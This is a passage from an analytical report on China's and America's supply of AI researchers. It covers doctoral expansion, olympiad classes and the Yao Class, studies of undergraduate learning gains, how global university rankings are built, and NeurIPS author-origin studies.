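Fewer of those may be traditional research degrees. In October 2024 the Communist Party and the government issued a joint directive on doctoral education, which the Shandong newspaper Qilu Evening News summarised in *提升博士专业学位授权点占比* (2024). The directive called for more doctoral students, stronger programmes in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, and a larger share of professional doctorates, which prepare people for advanced practice in a field such as engineering. CSET's figures were for research doctorates, so future Chinese totals may be harder to compare with them. The directive also told universities to do more to move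 unsuitable students out of doctoral programmes, which could bring the completion rate below 93 per cent.

### Foreign students in American doctoral programmes

People on temporary visas earned 39 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2023. The share was higher in the subjects closest to AI: 62 per cent in computing, 55 per cent in engineering and 53 per cent in mathematics and statistics. The Council of Economic Advisers found that non-citizens earned 59 per cent of 2022 doctorates in the fields it classed as relevant to AI. China's doctoral programmes are far less international. Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated that foreigners made up about 7 per cent of doctoral students there in 2018.

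Whether to count foreign students depends on the question, as it does for other degrees. CSET forecast that China would produce more than three times as many STEM doctorates as the United States if the American count included only domestic students. With the updated estimates, the ratio is about four to one. That ratio leaves out many people who will probably work in the United States, because most of the foreign graduates plan to stay.

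Chinese students are the largest group among them. The National Science Board counted 23,345 Chinese citizens on temporary visas who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2020 and 2023. That is about 5,800 a year, or roughly one in seven of all such doctorates. Any forecast of American doctorates therefore depends partly on how many Chinese graduates will want to go there and be able to get visas.

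### Is China training too many graduates?

China has more new graduates than its job market can easily absorb. In November 2026 the state news agency reported that pressure on employment remained high, with 12.7 million graduates that year (Xinhua's *Experts call for new approach to cultivate AI-ready talent* (2026)). Some traditional roles were shrinking, while demand grew for more advanced skills. State media have little reason to exaggerate graduates' difficulties, so the report is believable, but it doesn't separate computer science from other subjects.

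AI specialists were scarce when the ministry began expanding the AI major. Peterson quotes a 2020 report by a government talent centre, which found 23 candidates for every 100 vacancies in machine-learning engineering and only 13 for every 100 in algorithm research. The labour ministry estimated a shortage of more than 5 million AI workers that year, but it counted people who operate and maintain AI systems, and very few of those 5 million jobs can have been in research.

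The shortage figures predate the first graduates of the AI major, so they can't show whether the new programmes have since filled the gap. But they show how a surplus of graduates can exist alongside a shortage of researchers. An employer who needs someone to design a new training method won't hire a graduate who can only build websites, even if many apply.

Pay data have the same problem. Falling pay for new computer science graduates would be good evidence of too many programmers, or of less demand for junior ones, but not of too many AI researchers, because researchers are a tiny part of the group and employers pay them on a different scale. In the United States, the Council of Economic Advisers found that AI salaries were generally higher than those for other computing jobs, and cited a survey in which they rose by 10 to 13 per cent between 2021 and 2022. The number of job adverts asking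 for AI skills rose by 257 per cent from 2015 to 2023, against 52 per cent for all jobs. These figures are American and now old, but they show the AI job market diverging from the wider one.

A surplus of programmers does not increase the number of researchers when doctoral places are already full. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people graduate in computing each year, employers want 60,000 programmers, and doctoral programmes have 5,000 places. Programmers' pay falls and many graduates take other work, but the country still trains 5,000 researchers. If another 50,000 people study computing, pay falls further and universities have more applicants to choose from, but the number of researchers stays at 5,000 unless someone funds more doctoral places.

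China is funding doctoral places at a rate that may start to lower standards. The number of new doctoral students for every 100 people finishing a master's degree rose from 17 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, so doctoral places are growing faster than the main pool of applicants. Total doctoral enrolment rose by 11 per cent between the two years, while the number of full-time teachers at ordinary bachelor's universities rose by 3 per cent. Not all of those teachers supervise doctorates, but unless the number of supervisors grew much faster than the number of teachers, supervisors now have more students on average.

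Some of the demand for doctorates may come from the weak job market. In Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* (2024), academics warned that rapid expansion could leave more graduates struggling to find work. Students who stay at university mainly to avoid unemployment count the same in doctoral totals as those set on research, but they are probably less likely to become leading researchers.

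Zwetsloot and colleagues cite studies suggesting that, even before the latest expansion, most people with Chinese doctorates ended up in jobs with little or no research and development, though they call the evidence spotty. Similarly, fewer than half of Americans with doctorates work in research and development. If half of the 89,000 people who earned STEM doctorates in China in 2025 go into research, that is about 45,000 new researchers across every field from crop science to surgery, and only some of them will work in AI.

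## Judging how well the students are selected and taught

Degree counts treat every graduate alike, so they don't measure how much a typical student learns or how good the best ones are. In China, the best students may be much stronger than the typical student's progress would suggest. Tests from about ten years ago suggest that typical Chinese computing students made little progress at university. But a small group of Chinese teenagers gets an unusually demanding education in mathematics, science or programming before university.

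### The competition classes

Many leading Chinese high schools run special classes that train pupils for the international science olympiads, yearly contests in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. Wu (2026), a former pupil of one of these classes, estimates in the Financial Times feature *China’s genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off* that they take in 100,000 teenagers a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the number who register for the gaokao.

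Schools seem to choose the pupils themselves, often informally. Wu describes a Beijing school that called a 15-year-old's mother during the lockdowns of November 2022 and invited the boy to a test. He spent an hour solving university-level mathematics problems in a moving van. Wu's own school, in the eastern city of Hangzhou, recruited pupils based on their mathematics scores and brought in an education official to persuade two reluctant ones, including Wu, who wanted to write fiction.

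Each pupil concentrates on one or two competition subjects. By the end of the second year of high school, when the national contests take place, a physics competitor needs to have finished all three years of school physics and at least half of the university syllabus. Wu's class gave up history, geography and politics to make time, though many schools have since restored more English and Chinese literature. Informatics, the subject closest to AI, is now the most popular. Its contestants write programs to solve algorithmic problems.

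The main attraction is a chance to skip the gaokao. Since the 2000s, top prizewinners in the national contests have been able to gain direct admission to one of the 39 universities in Project 985, an older government list of leading institutions. Only about 3 per cent of the pupils manage this, which would be 3,000 a year on Wu's estimate. The rest have one year left to prepare for the gaokao, which their classmates have been working towards since they were 15 or 16. The success rate varies a lot between schools. In Wu's class, eight out of 50 qualified.

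Competition results are becoming less useful for avoiding the exam. According to Wu, the education authorities decided at the end of 2025 that only the top 10 per cent of national prizewinners could qualify for direct admission to Tsinghua and Peking universities.

Officials are also closing a route that starts even earlier, through classes named after the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau. These classes, in more than 50 schools, recruited about 3,000 pupils a year from the age of 12, and the best could go directly to Yau's mathematics programme at Tsinghua. Caixin's *China Phases Out Elite Math Programs in Push for Educational Equality* (2026) reports that the classes were to stop admissions in Beijing. Caixin's *Tsinghua Program Shows the Challenges of Nurturing World-Class Mathematicians* (2025) describes the Tsinghua programme as an eight-year track to a doctorate for no more than 100 students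 a year.

Some early routes into university remain open. China Daily's *Elite study program reforms, revives* describes a 15-year-old who went straight from middle school to a youth programme at Xi'an Jiaotong University without sitting the gaokao. The recent restrictions can't have affected China's current lead, since the pupils they apply to won't finish doctorates until the 2030s.

### The Yao Class

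The best-known destination for informatics medallists is the Yao Class, an undergraduate computer science programme at Tsinghua that takes about 30 students a year. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, left Princeton in 2004 and founded the programme in 2005. (Andrew Yao and Shing-Tung Yau are different people.) Wu reports that of the 27 students who entered in 2019, 24 had gold medals and the other three had come first in their provinces in the gaokao.

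According to Tsinghua University's *Welcome to Yao Class*, the programme differs from ordinary computing degrees by including more mathematics and theory, and an autumn of research in the fourth year at Tsinghua or another leading institution. A few students spend a semester at MIT or another foreign university. The course list, which seems to date from the early 2010s, has two machine-learning courses in the third year, so the Yao Class was teaching the subject well before the education ministry approved the first AI majors in 2019.

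Several Yao Class graduates have become prominent in AI. Lou Tiancheng, one of the first students, won a gold medal in the informatics olympiad and co-founded the robotaxi company Pony.ai. TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) credits Yao's former students with founding the AI company Megvii and says that others hold posts at Stanford and Princeton. Yu's *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, went from the Yao Class to Princeton and then OpenAI. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) says he had won medals in national and Asia-Pacific informatics contests. He was selected and taught as an undergraduate in China, but received his doctoral training at an American university.

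The Yao Class is far too small to account for China's lead in the number of AI researchers. At 30 students a year, it has admitted roughly 600 people since 2005. Even if all of them had been authors at NeurIPS in 2025, they would have made up less than 5 per cent of the authors with a first degree from China.

The competition classes as a whole are large enough to matter. Wu estimates that they have taken in about a million pupils in ten years, and that around 30,000 of those went directly to leading universities. But the NeurIPS studies trace authors back only to their first degrees, so they don't show how many attended these classes.

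### Selection or teaching?

Successful alumni are poor evidence that a class teaches well if it admits only exceptional pupils. About a third of Wu's 50 classmates now hold senior positions at technology-related companies in China and the United States. But the school had picked them for their mathematics scores, so many would probably have done well anywhere.

A fairer method would be to compare pupils who narrowly passed the entrance test with those who narrowly failed, because the two groups would be almost equally able. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in every 100 who narrowly passed later became researchers, compared with 25 in every 100 who narrowly failed. The class would then account for five of the 30. Wu makes no such comparison, and there is none in the profiles of the Yao Class.

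There are still reasons to think the classes have some effect. Their pupils learn university material two years early, alongside classmates who can keep up. Lou told Wu that the training encouraged independent learning on problems that even the teachers couldn't always solve, whereas the gaokao required rote learning. Lou is not a neutral judge, but the material does differ from the gaokao's.

The classes also influence what able pupils study. The official in Hangzhou was trying to turn Wu, a would-be novelist, into a scientist. Wu became a journalist, but was the only one in the class to choose a non-science degree. If some of the others would otherwise have studied law or literature, the class added to the supply of scientists even if its teaching was no better than elsewhere.

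Graduates of the Yao Class also benefit from its name and contacts. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*, Huang Zhiyi, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, says the name helped with applications for study abroad and university jobs. Hu Yuanming, who founded a graphics company, found it easier to hire people through the network. These advantages may help explain why so many alumni are prominent, but they don't show that the students learned more.

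Selection probably explains most of the Yao Class's success, since nearly all of the 2019 intake had won gold medals before they enrolled. The relative importance of selection and teaching is less clear for the high-school classes, because they admit far more pupils, and at a younger age.

### What typical students learned

The best evidence on ordinary students comes from a project led by Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford. *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021) summarises tests of more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering undergraduates in China, India and Russia. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

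The researchers tested students in mathematics, physics and critical thinking. Critical thinking here meant skills such as weighing evidence and telling causes from other kinds of explanation. They tested students on entry, at the end of the second year and at the end of the degree. Their only results for the United States were for critical thinking, and came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation.

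| | China | India | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking on entry | High | Lowest | Above India | Level with China |
| Change over the degree | Decline | No gain | No gain | Large gain |
| Mathematics on entry | Highest | Lowest | Middle | No data |
| Change over two years | None or decline | Gain | Gain | No data |
| Physics on entry | Highest | Level with Russia | Level with India | No data |
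| Change over two years | None or decline | Gain | No clear gain | No data |

Chinese students therefore arrived with a clear lead in mathematics and physics and lost much of it within two years. *University Education in China*, a brief from Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), goes further and says that STEM skills declined over the four years of the degree. The published gains in mathematics and physics cover only the first two years, so a four-year decline is well supported only for critical thinking.

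Loyalka and colleagues found that elite universities in China, India and Russia admitted stronger students but didn't improve their skills more than other universities did. HSE University, the project's Russian partner, reports in *Researchers Assess Student Performance in Mathematics, Physics, and Critical Thinking* that students' skills fell at both elite and other universities in China, though by different amounts.

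Poor motivation could produce similar results, since students who have settled into university may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. HSE University says the researchers offered all students the same incentives and checked whether differences in motivation could have changed the results. That makes poor motivation a less likely explanation, though it is hard to rule out completely.

### Computer science at the end of the degree

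An earlier paper from the same project, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2019, covers a field closer to AI. The researchers gave final-year computer science students in China, India and Russia a two-hour ETS exam on programming, algorithms, software engineering and related topics. According to Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* (2019), they tested 678 students in China, 364 in India and 551 in Russia, and used ETS's results for 6,847 Americans.

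The Americans scored between 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than students in the other three countries. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 puts the average American ahead of about 80 per cent of the students in the other group, which matches the percentage in Stanford News.

The gap was just as large at the top universities. *Who Trains the Best Computer Scientists?*, a World Bank paper by some of the project's researchers, puts the American lead among elite universities at about 0.85 standard deviations. Students at elite Chinese universities scored about the same as students at non-elite American universities.

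Foreign students don't explain the American lead. About 89 per cent of the American sample said English was their only best language, and the lead remained when the researchers counted only those students.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The American scores came from ETS's existing data, whereas the researchers drew the other samples and ran the tests themselves. The exam was also designed for American degrees, so the researchers chose foreign programmes with similar course requirements and content. Small differences in the syllabus may still have favoured the Americans, but they are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

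The World Bank paper suggests that Chinese programmes may add the least, because Chinese students started well ahead of Indians and Russians and finished level with them. This fits the 2021 results, but the comparison uses different skills at the start and end of the degree, and a student can forget some physics while learning a lot of computer science.

Later research on critical thinking is less clear. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026) combined 79 studies with 8,860 participants, all using the same American test or its Chinese version. The average score was 43 per cent, which the test's manual rates as moderate, and scores did not differ significantly by year of study. This is consistent with students failing to improve, but doesn't confirm that they get worse.

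The meta-analysis is only a partial check, because it doesn't cover mathematics, physics or computing, and its studies average just 112 participants. Qu and colleagues also mention research in which 1,042 students at top Chinese universities outscored Americans on a different critical-thinking test. The American advantage may be smaller at top universities, or may depend on which test is used and which students take it.

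### Why progress might have stalled

Loyalka's main explanation is that Chinese students have little reason to work hard once they get into university. In Times Higher Education's *Many science courses ‘fail to improve critical thinking’* (2021), he says that most are "virtually guaranteed to pass their classes" and graduate on time. Employers judge applicants by the university they attended, so getting into a selective one matters more than doing well there.

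Igor Chirikov, another of the researchers, emphasizes teaching more. He told HSE University that Chinese universities rely heavily on lectures and that their instructors are less demanding than those in India and Russia. The two explanations are compatible, since lecturers who pass everyone have less need to find out what their students have learned.

Some evidence on study habits supports both. In *Quality of effort in college activities and learning gains*, a case study, Chinese undergraduates reported putting less effort into their courses and having less contact with teaching staff than American norms. They also reported greater gains in science and technology than the Americans, which doesn't fit well with the test results. But students' own estimates of their learning are weaker evidence than an exam.

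Exam-led schooling may have worn students out. Stanford Graduate School of Education quotes Loyalka as saying that they are "exhausted by the time they reach college". The entry tests may also have assessed Chinese students at their peak, just after years of drilling for the gaokao. In that case, some of the later decline would come from computing students forgetting school physics they no longer needed. However, many Indian students also prepare intensively for entrance exams, and their scores rose in both subjects.

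Weak incentives are the most convincing explanation for the average student, but they probably apply less to future researchers. Students who want a doctoral place at a leading university, in China or abroad, usually need good marks or research experience, so they have a reason to keep working even if everyone around them is certain to graduate.

### The age of the data

The test results are now about ten years old. Hernández reported the project's first findings in the New York Times in July 2016 (*Study Finds Chinese Students Excel in Critical Thinking. Until College*). *Calibrating the Test of Relational Reasoning*, which uses data from the same project, dates some of the Russian testing to late 2016 and April 2017.

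The results predate the AI major and the recent growth in doctoral places, and teaching may have improved or worsened since, so they are a weak guide to Chinese universities today. They are more useful for judging the people now doing AI research. Someone who entered university in 2015 at 18 is now about 29, so the tests covered the same generation as many of today's younger researchers.

### The average and the upper tail

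The supply of elite AI researchers depends more on the students far above the average (the upper tail of the distribution) than on the average itself. But the average can affect how many students are in that tail, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that skill in computing follows a bell curve with the same spread in China and the United States, and that the American average is 0.85 standard deviations higher. Suppose also that only people at least three standard deviations above the Chinese average can become elite researchers. About 1.6 per cent of American graduates would qualify, compared with 0.13 per cent of Chinese graduates. Although China awarded 5.2 times as many bachelor's degrees in engineering and computing in 2020, the United States would produce more than twice as many elite researchers.

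In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample, authors with a first degree from China outnumbered those with one from the United States by 4.4 to one, so the model is wrong by a factor of about ten.

Several of the model's assumptions could be wrong. The ETS exam may not measure the skills that research requires, doctoral training may make up for weak undergraduate teaching, or a larger share of able Chinese graduates may choose research. The model also assumes that skills vary equally in both countries, which is doubtful because China gives its most promising pupils a very different education from everyone else. If the spread of skills were about 35 per cent wider in China than in America, the model would produce roughly the real ratio without any change in the averages.

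A wider spread would be hard to see in the test results. If 3,000 competition winners a year enter university directly and nearly all take STEM degrees, they make up about one in 550 of China's STEM bachelor's graduates. A random sample of 678 students would include about one of them. China could therefore have many exceptional students despite its low average in the 2019 paper.

Olympiad winners can't be the only highly talented people. Many Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors come from outside the most famous universities, and some people only become good at research in their twenties. Better undergraduate teaching would probably help these late developers most, and the test results suggest that China has been wasting some of their ability.

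Raising the share of students who study STEM is a less direct way to find more elite researchers. The competition classes already steer many of the most able pupils into science, so the extra students would mostly be less able.

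## Reading the global rankings of Chinese universities

Chinese universities take most of the top ten places in two well-known global rankings, even though tests showed that ordinary Chinese computing students made little progress at university. Both results can be true, because rankings barely measure what undergraduates learn. They measure research and, in some cases, a university's reputation among academics and employers.

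### Positions in 2026

| Ranking | What it mainly counts | Highest university in mainland China | Mainland universities near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Ranking, 2025 edition | Journal papers | Zhejiang, 1st | 8 of the top 10 |
| Nature Index 2026 | Papers in selected journals | Zhejiang, 1st | 9 of the top 10 |
| Shanghai ranking 2026 | Prizes, papers, highly cited researchers | Tsinghua, 18th | 16 of the top 100 |
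| Times Higher Education 2027 | Reputation, citations, income, staffing | Tsinghua, 11th | 17 of the top 200 |
| QS 2027 | Reputation, citations per staff member | Peking, 13th | 2 of the top 20 |

Times Higher Education and QS, a British higher-education company, date their rankings a year ahead, so both 2027 editions appeared in 2026. The Leiden positions are from the 2025 edition, which covers papers from 2020 to 2023. The 2026 edition, which followed in November, is the last to offer a version that uses Web of Science, a commercial database of journals, according to *The CWTS Leiden Ranking 2026* (van Eck, Neijssel and Waltman, 2026). From 2027 the ranking will rely entirely on an open database, OpenAlex, so Chinese universities may seem to rise or fall that year only because the data changed.

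### What each ranking counts

The Leiden Ranking, produced by CWTS at Leiden University, has no official order. Users choose the measure, and news reports usually use the number of papers. *Chinese universities rise rapidly in global research output, says Dutch researcher* (Shao, 2026) reported eight Chinese universities in the top ten on that measure. For 2006 to 2009, the United States had seven of the top ten and Zhejiang was the only Chinese university in the top 25, according to the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. The traditional edition counts articles and reviews in core journals, as IREG Observatory's *CWTS Leiden moves to open ranking* explains. Much AI research appears at conferences instead, so the ranking does not count it.

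The Nature Index, from the publisher Springer Nature, covers a much smaller set of journals. *中国继续领跑2026自然指数榜单 唯一实现两位数增长* (冯, 2026) puts the number at 177, plus the proceedings of one conference. Springer Nature chose the newest additions by asking more than 4,000 researchers where they would prefer to publish their most important work. The main measure, Share, divides credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's five authors work at Zhejiang University, the university gets 0.4.

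China's lead in the Nature Index is largest in subjects far from AI. In chemistry, China had 53 per cent of the Share in 2025 and the United States had 15 per cent, according to *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (Yue and Guo, 2026).

The Shanghai ranking began at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2003, and an independent consultancy now runs it. China Daily's *Chinese mainland holds strong in 2025 top world universities rankings* (2025) lists the ranking's criteria: Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals won by alumni and staff, articles in Nature and Science, highly cited researchers, all indexed articles, and performance per head. Prizes account for 30 per cent of the score. *中国内地16所大学上榜软科世界大学学术排名百强* (许, 2026) reports that Harvard has been first for 24 years running, followed in 2026 by Stanford and MIT.

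The number of Chinese universities in the Shanghai ranking's top 100 rose from 13 to 16 in a year. The change is smaller than it looks, because the three newcomers are 89th, 97th and 98th, and two of them only just made the list. The United States still has 37 universities in the top 100, according to China Daily's *Chinese universities shine in 2026 global rankings* (2026).

Times Higher Education combines 17 indicators into five scores. Times Higher Education's *Top universities in China 2027* gives all five for each of 103 universities, and they fit this formula:

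overall = 0.295 × teaching + 0.29 × research environment + 0.3 × research quality + 0.04 × industry + 0.075 × international outlook

Tsinghua's scores, in the same order, are 96, 99.3, 94.1, 100 and 60.6, which give 93.9 overall. A survey of academics makes up more than half the weight of the first two scores. The research quality score uses citations.

QS relies on opinion even more. Ross (2026), in *Unwinding reputation in the rankings*, puts reputation at just over 45 per cent of the total score. QS asks academics and employers which universities they rate highly. Academics can't vote for their own university, and votes from abroad count for more than domestic ones. The rest includes citations per member of staff, the ratio of students to staff, and the shares of foreign students and staff.

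CSRankings, a website that the American computer scientist Emery Berger set up, comes closest to a ranking of AI departments. It counts papers by current academic staff at selective computer science conferences and splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors. It ignores citations and reputation. Users pick the years and fields, so a university has no single position in AI. For example, selecting only the narrower field that the site calls "artificial intelligence" leaves out NeurIPS papers, which count under "machine learning". The site does not adjust for the number of staff, so it favours large departments.

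### Why papers and reputation give different results

Research output can grow within a few years of new funding, but prizes and reputations take much longer. A Nobel Prize often recognises work from decades earlier, when Chinese universities had little money for research. Academics surveyed about a university's reputation may judge it by what they learned about it as students.

QS's own data fit this explanation. Wei (2026) says in *China's new phase of global competition* that the academic reputation of Chinese universities is rising but still lags behind their research. According to BlueSky Thinking's *QS World University Ranking 2027*, mainland Chinese universities in the top 200 have an average score of 98.9 for citations per staff member, compared with 68.0 for American ones.

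Part of that gap arises because the averages cover only universities in the top 200. A university with a modest reputation needs excellent citation scores to rank that high, while a famous one can do it with ordinary scores. The averages therefore exaggerate how far ahead Chinese research is in general.

Chinese universities also lose ranking points on internationalisation. Their average QS score for foreign students is 26.8, compared with 91.1 for British universities in the top 200. In the Times Higher Education formula, a perfect score for international outlook would add three points to Tsinghua's total. That might lift it into the top ten, but it would not show that Tsinghua trains Chinese AI researchers any better.

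### Zhejiang University under different formulas

| Measure | Zhejiang's position |
|---|---|
| Leiden, number of papers | 1st |
| Nature Index, Share | 1st among academic institutions |
| Leiden, number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent | 4th |
| QS, overall | Outside the top 20 |
| Shanghai, overall | 24th |
| Times Higher Education, overall | Joint 34th |
| Times Higher Education, research quality score | 10th in China |

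The first three measures are size-dependent, so a university that doubles in size without getting any better doubles its score. Size-independent measures use a share or an average. Suppose one university publishes 10,000 papers, 150 of them in the most-cited 1 per cent, and another publishes 4,000, with 100 in that group. The first has more top papers, but the second has a higher share of them, at 2.5 per cent against 1.5 per cent.

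Zhejiang resembles the first university. The three universities ahead of it on top papers were Harvard, Tsinghua and Stanford, according to 知识分子's *浙大登顶，哈佛跌落，自然指数10年榜首首次易主* (2026). All three published fewer papers than Zhejiang, so a higher share of their papers must have been top papers. Zhejiang is therefore fourth at best by share, and many smaller universities are probably ahead of it too.

Harvard would very probably have stayed ahead of Zhejiang University at the top of the Nature Index without a change in the rules. The 2026 edition was the first to include applied science in the main table, which added about 20,200 papers. Chinese institutions had produced 56 per cent of the applied-science output in the previous year's index, and at that rate they would account for about 11,300 of the new papers. Zhejiang's Share was 1,276.9 and Harvard's 1,259.0, so Zhejiang, which is third in the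 world in applied science, needed less than 0.2 per cent of those Chinese papers to cover the gap. Harvard gained from the new social science journals, but they added only about 2,000 papers.

Zhejiang would still have been catching up fast. With the new journals included in both years, Harvard's Share grew by 0.6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the rest of the top ten grew by about 15 per cent or more. 知识分子 suggests that the American government's freeze on $2.2 billion of Harvard's funding in April 2025 may have contributed, but the freeze can't explain much of the difference, since most papers published in 2025 reported work from earlier years.

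Zhejiang's place in the Times Higher Education ranking depends heavily on teaching and research environment, the two scores that include reputation. They account for ten of the 13 points separating it from Tsinghua overall. But Zhejiang is also behind nine other Chinese universities on research quality, which doesn't include reputation. One of them is Hunan University, which is joint 263rd in the world overall.

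Tsinghua's position varies less. It is second in the Leiden Ranking by top papers, third among academic institutions in the Nature Index, 11th in Times Higher Education, 14th in QS and 18th in Shanghai. Ranking near the top under such different formulas is stronger evidence that a university is good than leading on volume alone.

Size-dependent measures are still useful for questions about a country's supply of researchers, which depends on how many people its universities train. Size-independent measures are better for judging what a university does for each student, though none of these rankings measures that directly.

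### How better universities could produce more AI researchers

More money and staff is the best-supported explanation. In Times Higher Education's *Asia University Rankings 2026*, Simon Marginson, who studies higher education at Bristol and Oxford, attributes China's rise to sustained government investment in research and universities. Ross describes targeted funding for laboratories and recruitment, with some scholars who return from abroad earning twice as much as local colleagues. This money improves a university's ranking and, separately, lets it train more people, so the ranking itself need not have any effect.

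China has recruited few academics from the United States so far, given the size of the American university system. *Once globally preeminent, U.S. universities are sliding into decline* (Marcus, 2026) reports that at least 85 academics from many fields have left American universities for China since the start of 2024. Even a few could matter a great deal, since one well-known professor may train dozens of doctoral students. Jun Liu, a former Harvard professor, joined Tsinghua in 2025 to lead its new department of statistics and data science. He says in *Move over Harvard and MIT* (Fore, 2025) that capital and government support for research attract AI talent.

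There is less evidence that doctoral supervision has improved. A student in China is now more likely to find a supervisor whose work other researchers cite. But an active researcher may have little time for each student, and Wei says staff-student ratios are under pressure at some Chinese universities. Nationally, doctoral enrolment is also growing faster than the number of teachers.

Better universities could also give students less reason to go abroad, though this effect is plausible but unproven. More Chinese-educated researchers now work in China, but the Carnegie Endowment attributes this to jobs and visas, not rankings. Marcus adds that many American doctoral programmes are admitting fewer students or none, which would keep some people in China however good its universities were. Researchers could test the effect fairly by following students with offers from both countries and checking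 whether more of them chose China as its universities improved, after allowing for visas and job prospects.

### Where NeurIPS authors studied and worked

NeurIPS author lists allow a more direct comparison. In The Economist's study of the 2025 conference, nine of the ten universities where the most authors took their first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4 per cent of authors and MIT for 1 per cent.

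That result looks much more like the publication tables than the reputation-based ones. Harvard, Stanford and MIT are the top three in the Shanghai ranking, but at most one of them can be among The Economist's ten, since only one of the ten is outside China. Subject alone doesn't explain the difference, because Peking University, in tenth place, is the only Chinese university in the computer science top ten of Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings by Subject 2026*.

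University size explains much of Tsinghua's lead over MIT. If the percentages hold for all 25,677 authors, about 1,030 studied at Tsinghua and 260 at MIT. Tsinghua admits roughly 3,500 undergraduates a year and MIT about 1,100. Relative to one year's intake, that is 29 authors per 100 places at Tsinghua and 23 at MIT. Rounding in the percentages could reverse this gap. On this evidence, an MIT undergraduate is about as likely as a Tsinghua one to become a NeurIPS author.

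The dates also make it hard to credit the rise in the rankings with China's lead in AI researchers. A 38-year-old author in 2025 probably started university around 2005. Tsinghua was not in Leiden's top 25 for 2006 to 2009, but it already admitted many of the country's highest gaokao scorers. The students' ability may explain more of its success than the quality of its research does. Any effect of today's higher rankings on undergraduates will mostly show up in the author lists of the 2030s.

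The Carnegie Endowment's table of leading institutions instead appears to count where authors work. Carnegie writes in one place of institutions "producing" top talent, but Google ranked first in 2022, and Google doesn't award degrees. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reads the table the same way. Doctoral students probably count as working at their universities, which would help universities with many of them.

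In 2025 Peking University was first, Tsinghua second and KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, third. Singapore's two leading universities were 13th and 16th. Zhejiang, first in both publication tables, was not in the top three. KAIST had climbed twelve places since 2022 but is outside the top ten of the Nature Index and the top 15 of Times Higher Education. Publication tables therefore show China as the leading country but are a poor guide to which universities have the most AI researchers.

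Reputation-based rankings do worse. The University of Oxford has been first in Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings* for eleven years in a row, up to the 2027 edition, and ETH Zurich is third in the same company's computer science table. Both dropped out of Carnegie's top 30 between 2022 and 2025. They may have done so without getting worse at AI, because the conference grew and an institution whose number of authors stayed the same would have fallen behind those that expanded.

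### Whether the publication counts are inflated

Some of the growth in Chinese papers may reflect how universities pay and promote staff. David Zweig, a political scientist in Hong Kong, says in Ross's article that the higher salaries for returning scholars come with greater demands for publications. People who need a certain number of papers may split one good study into several or choose safe topics. Chinese officials have been trying to end what they call the "five-only" approach, which judges academics by papers, talent titles, job ranks, degrees and awards. Wei thinks this reform is already leading universities to focus less on the number of papers.

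Van Eck and colleagues warn that paper mills, businesses that produce fake research articles, can seriously distort citation statistics and may affect university rankings. They also note that AI makes it easier to write large numbers of papers with little or no new insight. The warning applies to every country, and especially to rankings based on the number of papers.

Highly selective measures give some protection against padded publication lists, because padding does not by itself produce papers in the most-cited 1 per cent, where Tsinghua is second in the world. But citations can mislead too, since China has so many researchers that a paper can be cited often without much notice abroad. In Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2026*, mainland China had the seventh-highest research quality score of 32 countries but did far worse on international co-authorship. That could mean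 that many Chinese papers circulate mainly within China, but it could equally mean that researchers in a very large country have less need of foreign partners.

NeurIPS avoids the citation problem, because it accepts papers before anyone has had much chance to cite them, and its reviewers don't see the authors' names. But if universities reward conference papers, their staff will still submit more of them, and more will get in. Counting authors also has a weakness, because a paper with ten authors adds ten people to the total. If Chinese teams list more authors per paper than American ones, the count exaggerates their share. CSRankings largely avoids this by splitting the credit for each paper among its authors.

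Tsinghua's AI output is both large and influential. Fore reports that the university has produced more of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers than any other. Its researchers filed 4,986 patents in AI and machine learning between 2005 and 2024. It now generates more of these patents each year than MIT, Stanford, Princeton and Harvard combined, but American institutions still hold many of the most influential AI patents.

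## Tracing AI researchers back to their first degrees

Studies of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, look up where its authors studied. Unlike degree counts, they cover only people who went on to publish AI research. Two studies of the 2025 conference found that between 51 and 57 per cent of the authors had a first degree from China, compared with 12 or 13 per cent from the United States.

### How the studies work

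1. Take the list of papers that NeurIPS accepted in a given year.
2. Draw a random sample, either of individual authors or of whole papers.
3. Search CVs and personal pages for each author's first degree, graduate degree and current employer.
4. Assign a country to each of the three.
5. Divide the number of authors in each country by the size of the sample.

Yao Shunyu, who went from Tsinghua to Princeton, OpenAI and then Tencent, would count under China by first degree and under the United States by doctorate. By workplace, he would count under either country, depending on when the data were collected.

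The fourth step requires judgement. A Chinese researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for example, works in China for an American company. In its first attempt, the think tank MacroPolo classified researchers by their employer's headquarters, so it counted such people as working for an American institution. It counted institutions headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese. These studies also count current graduate students as working at their universities, so a "workplace" is often a place of study.

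### The counts from 2018 to 2022

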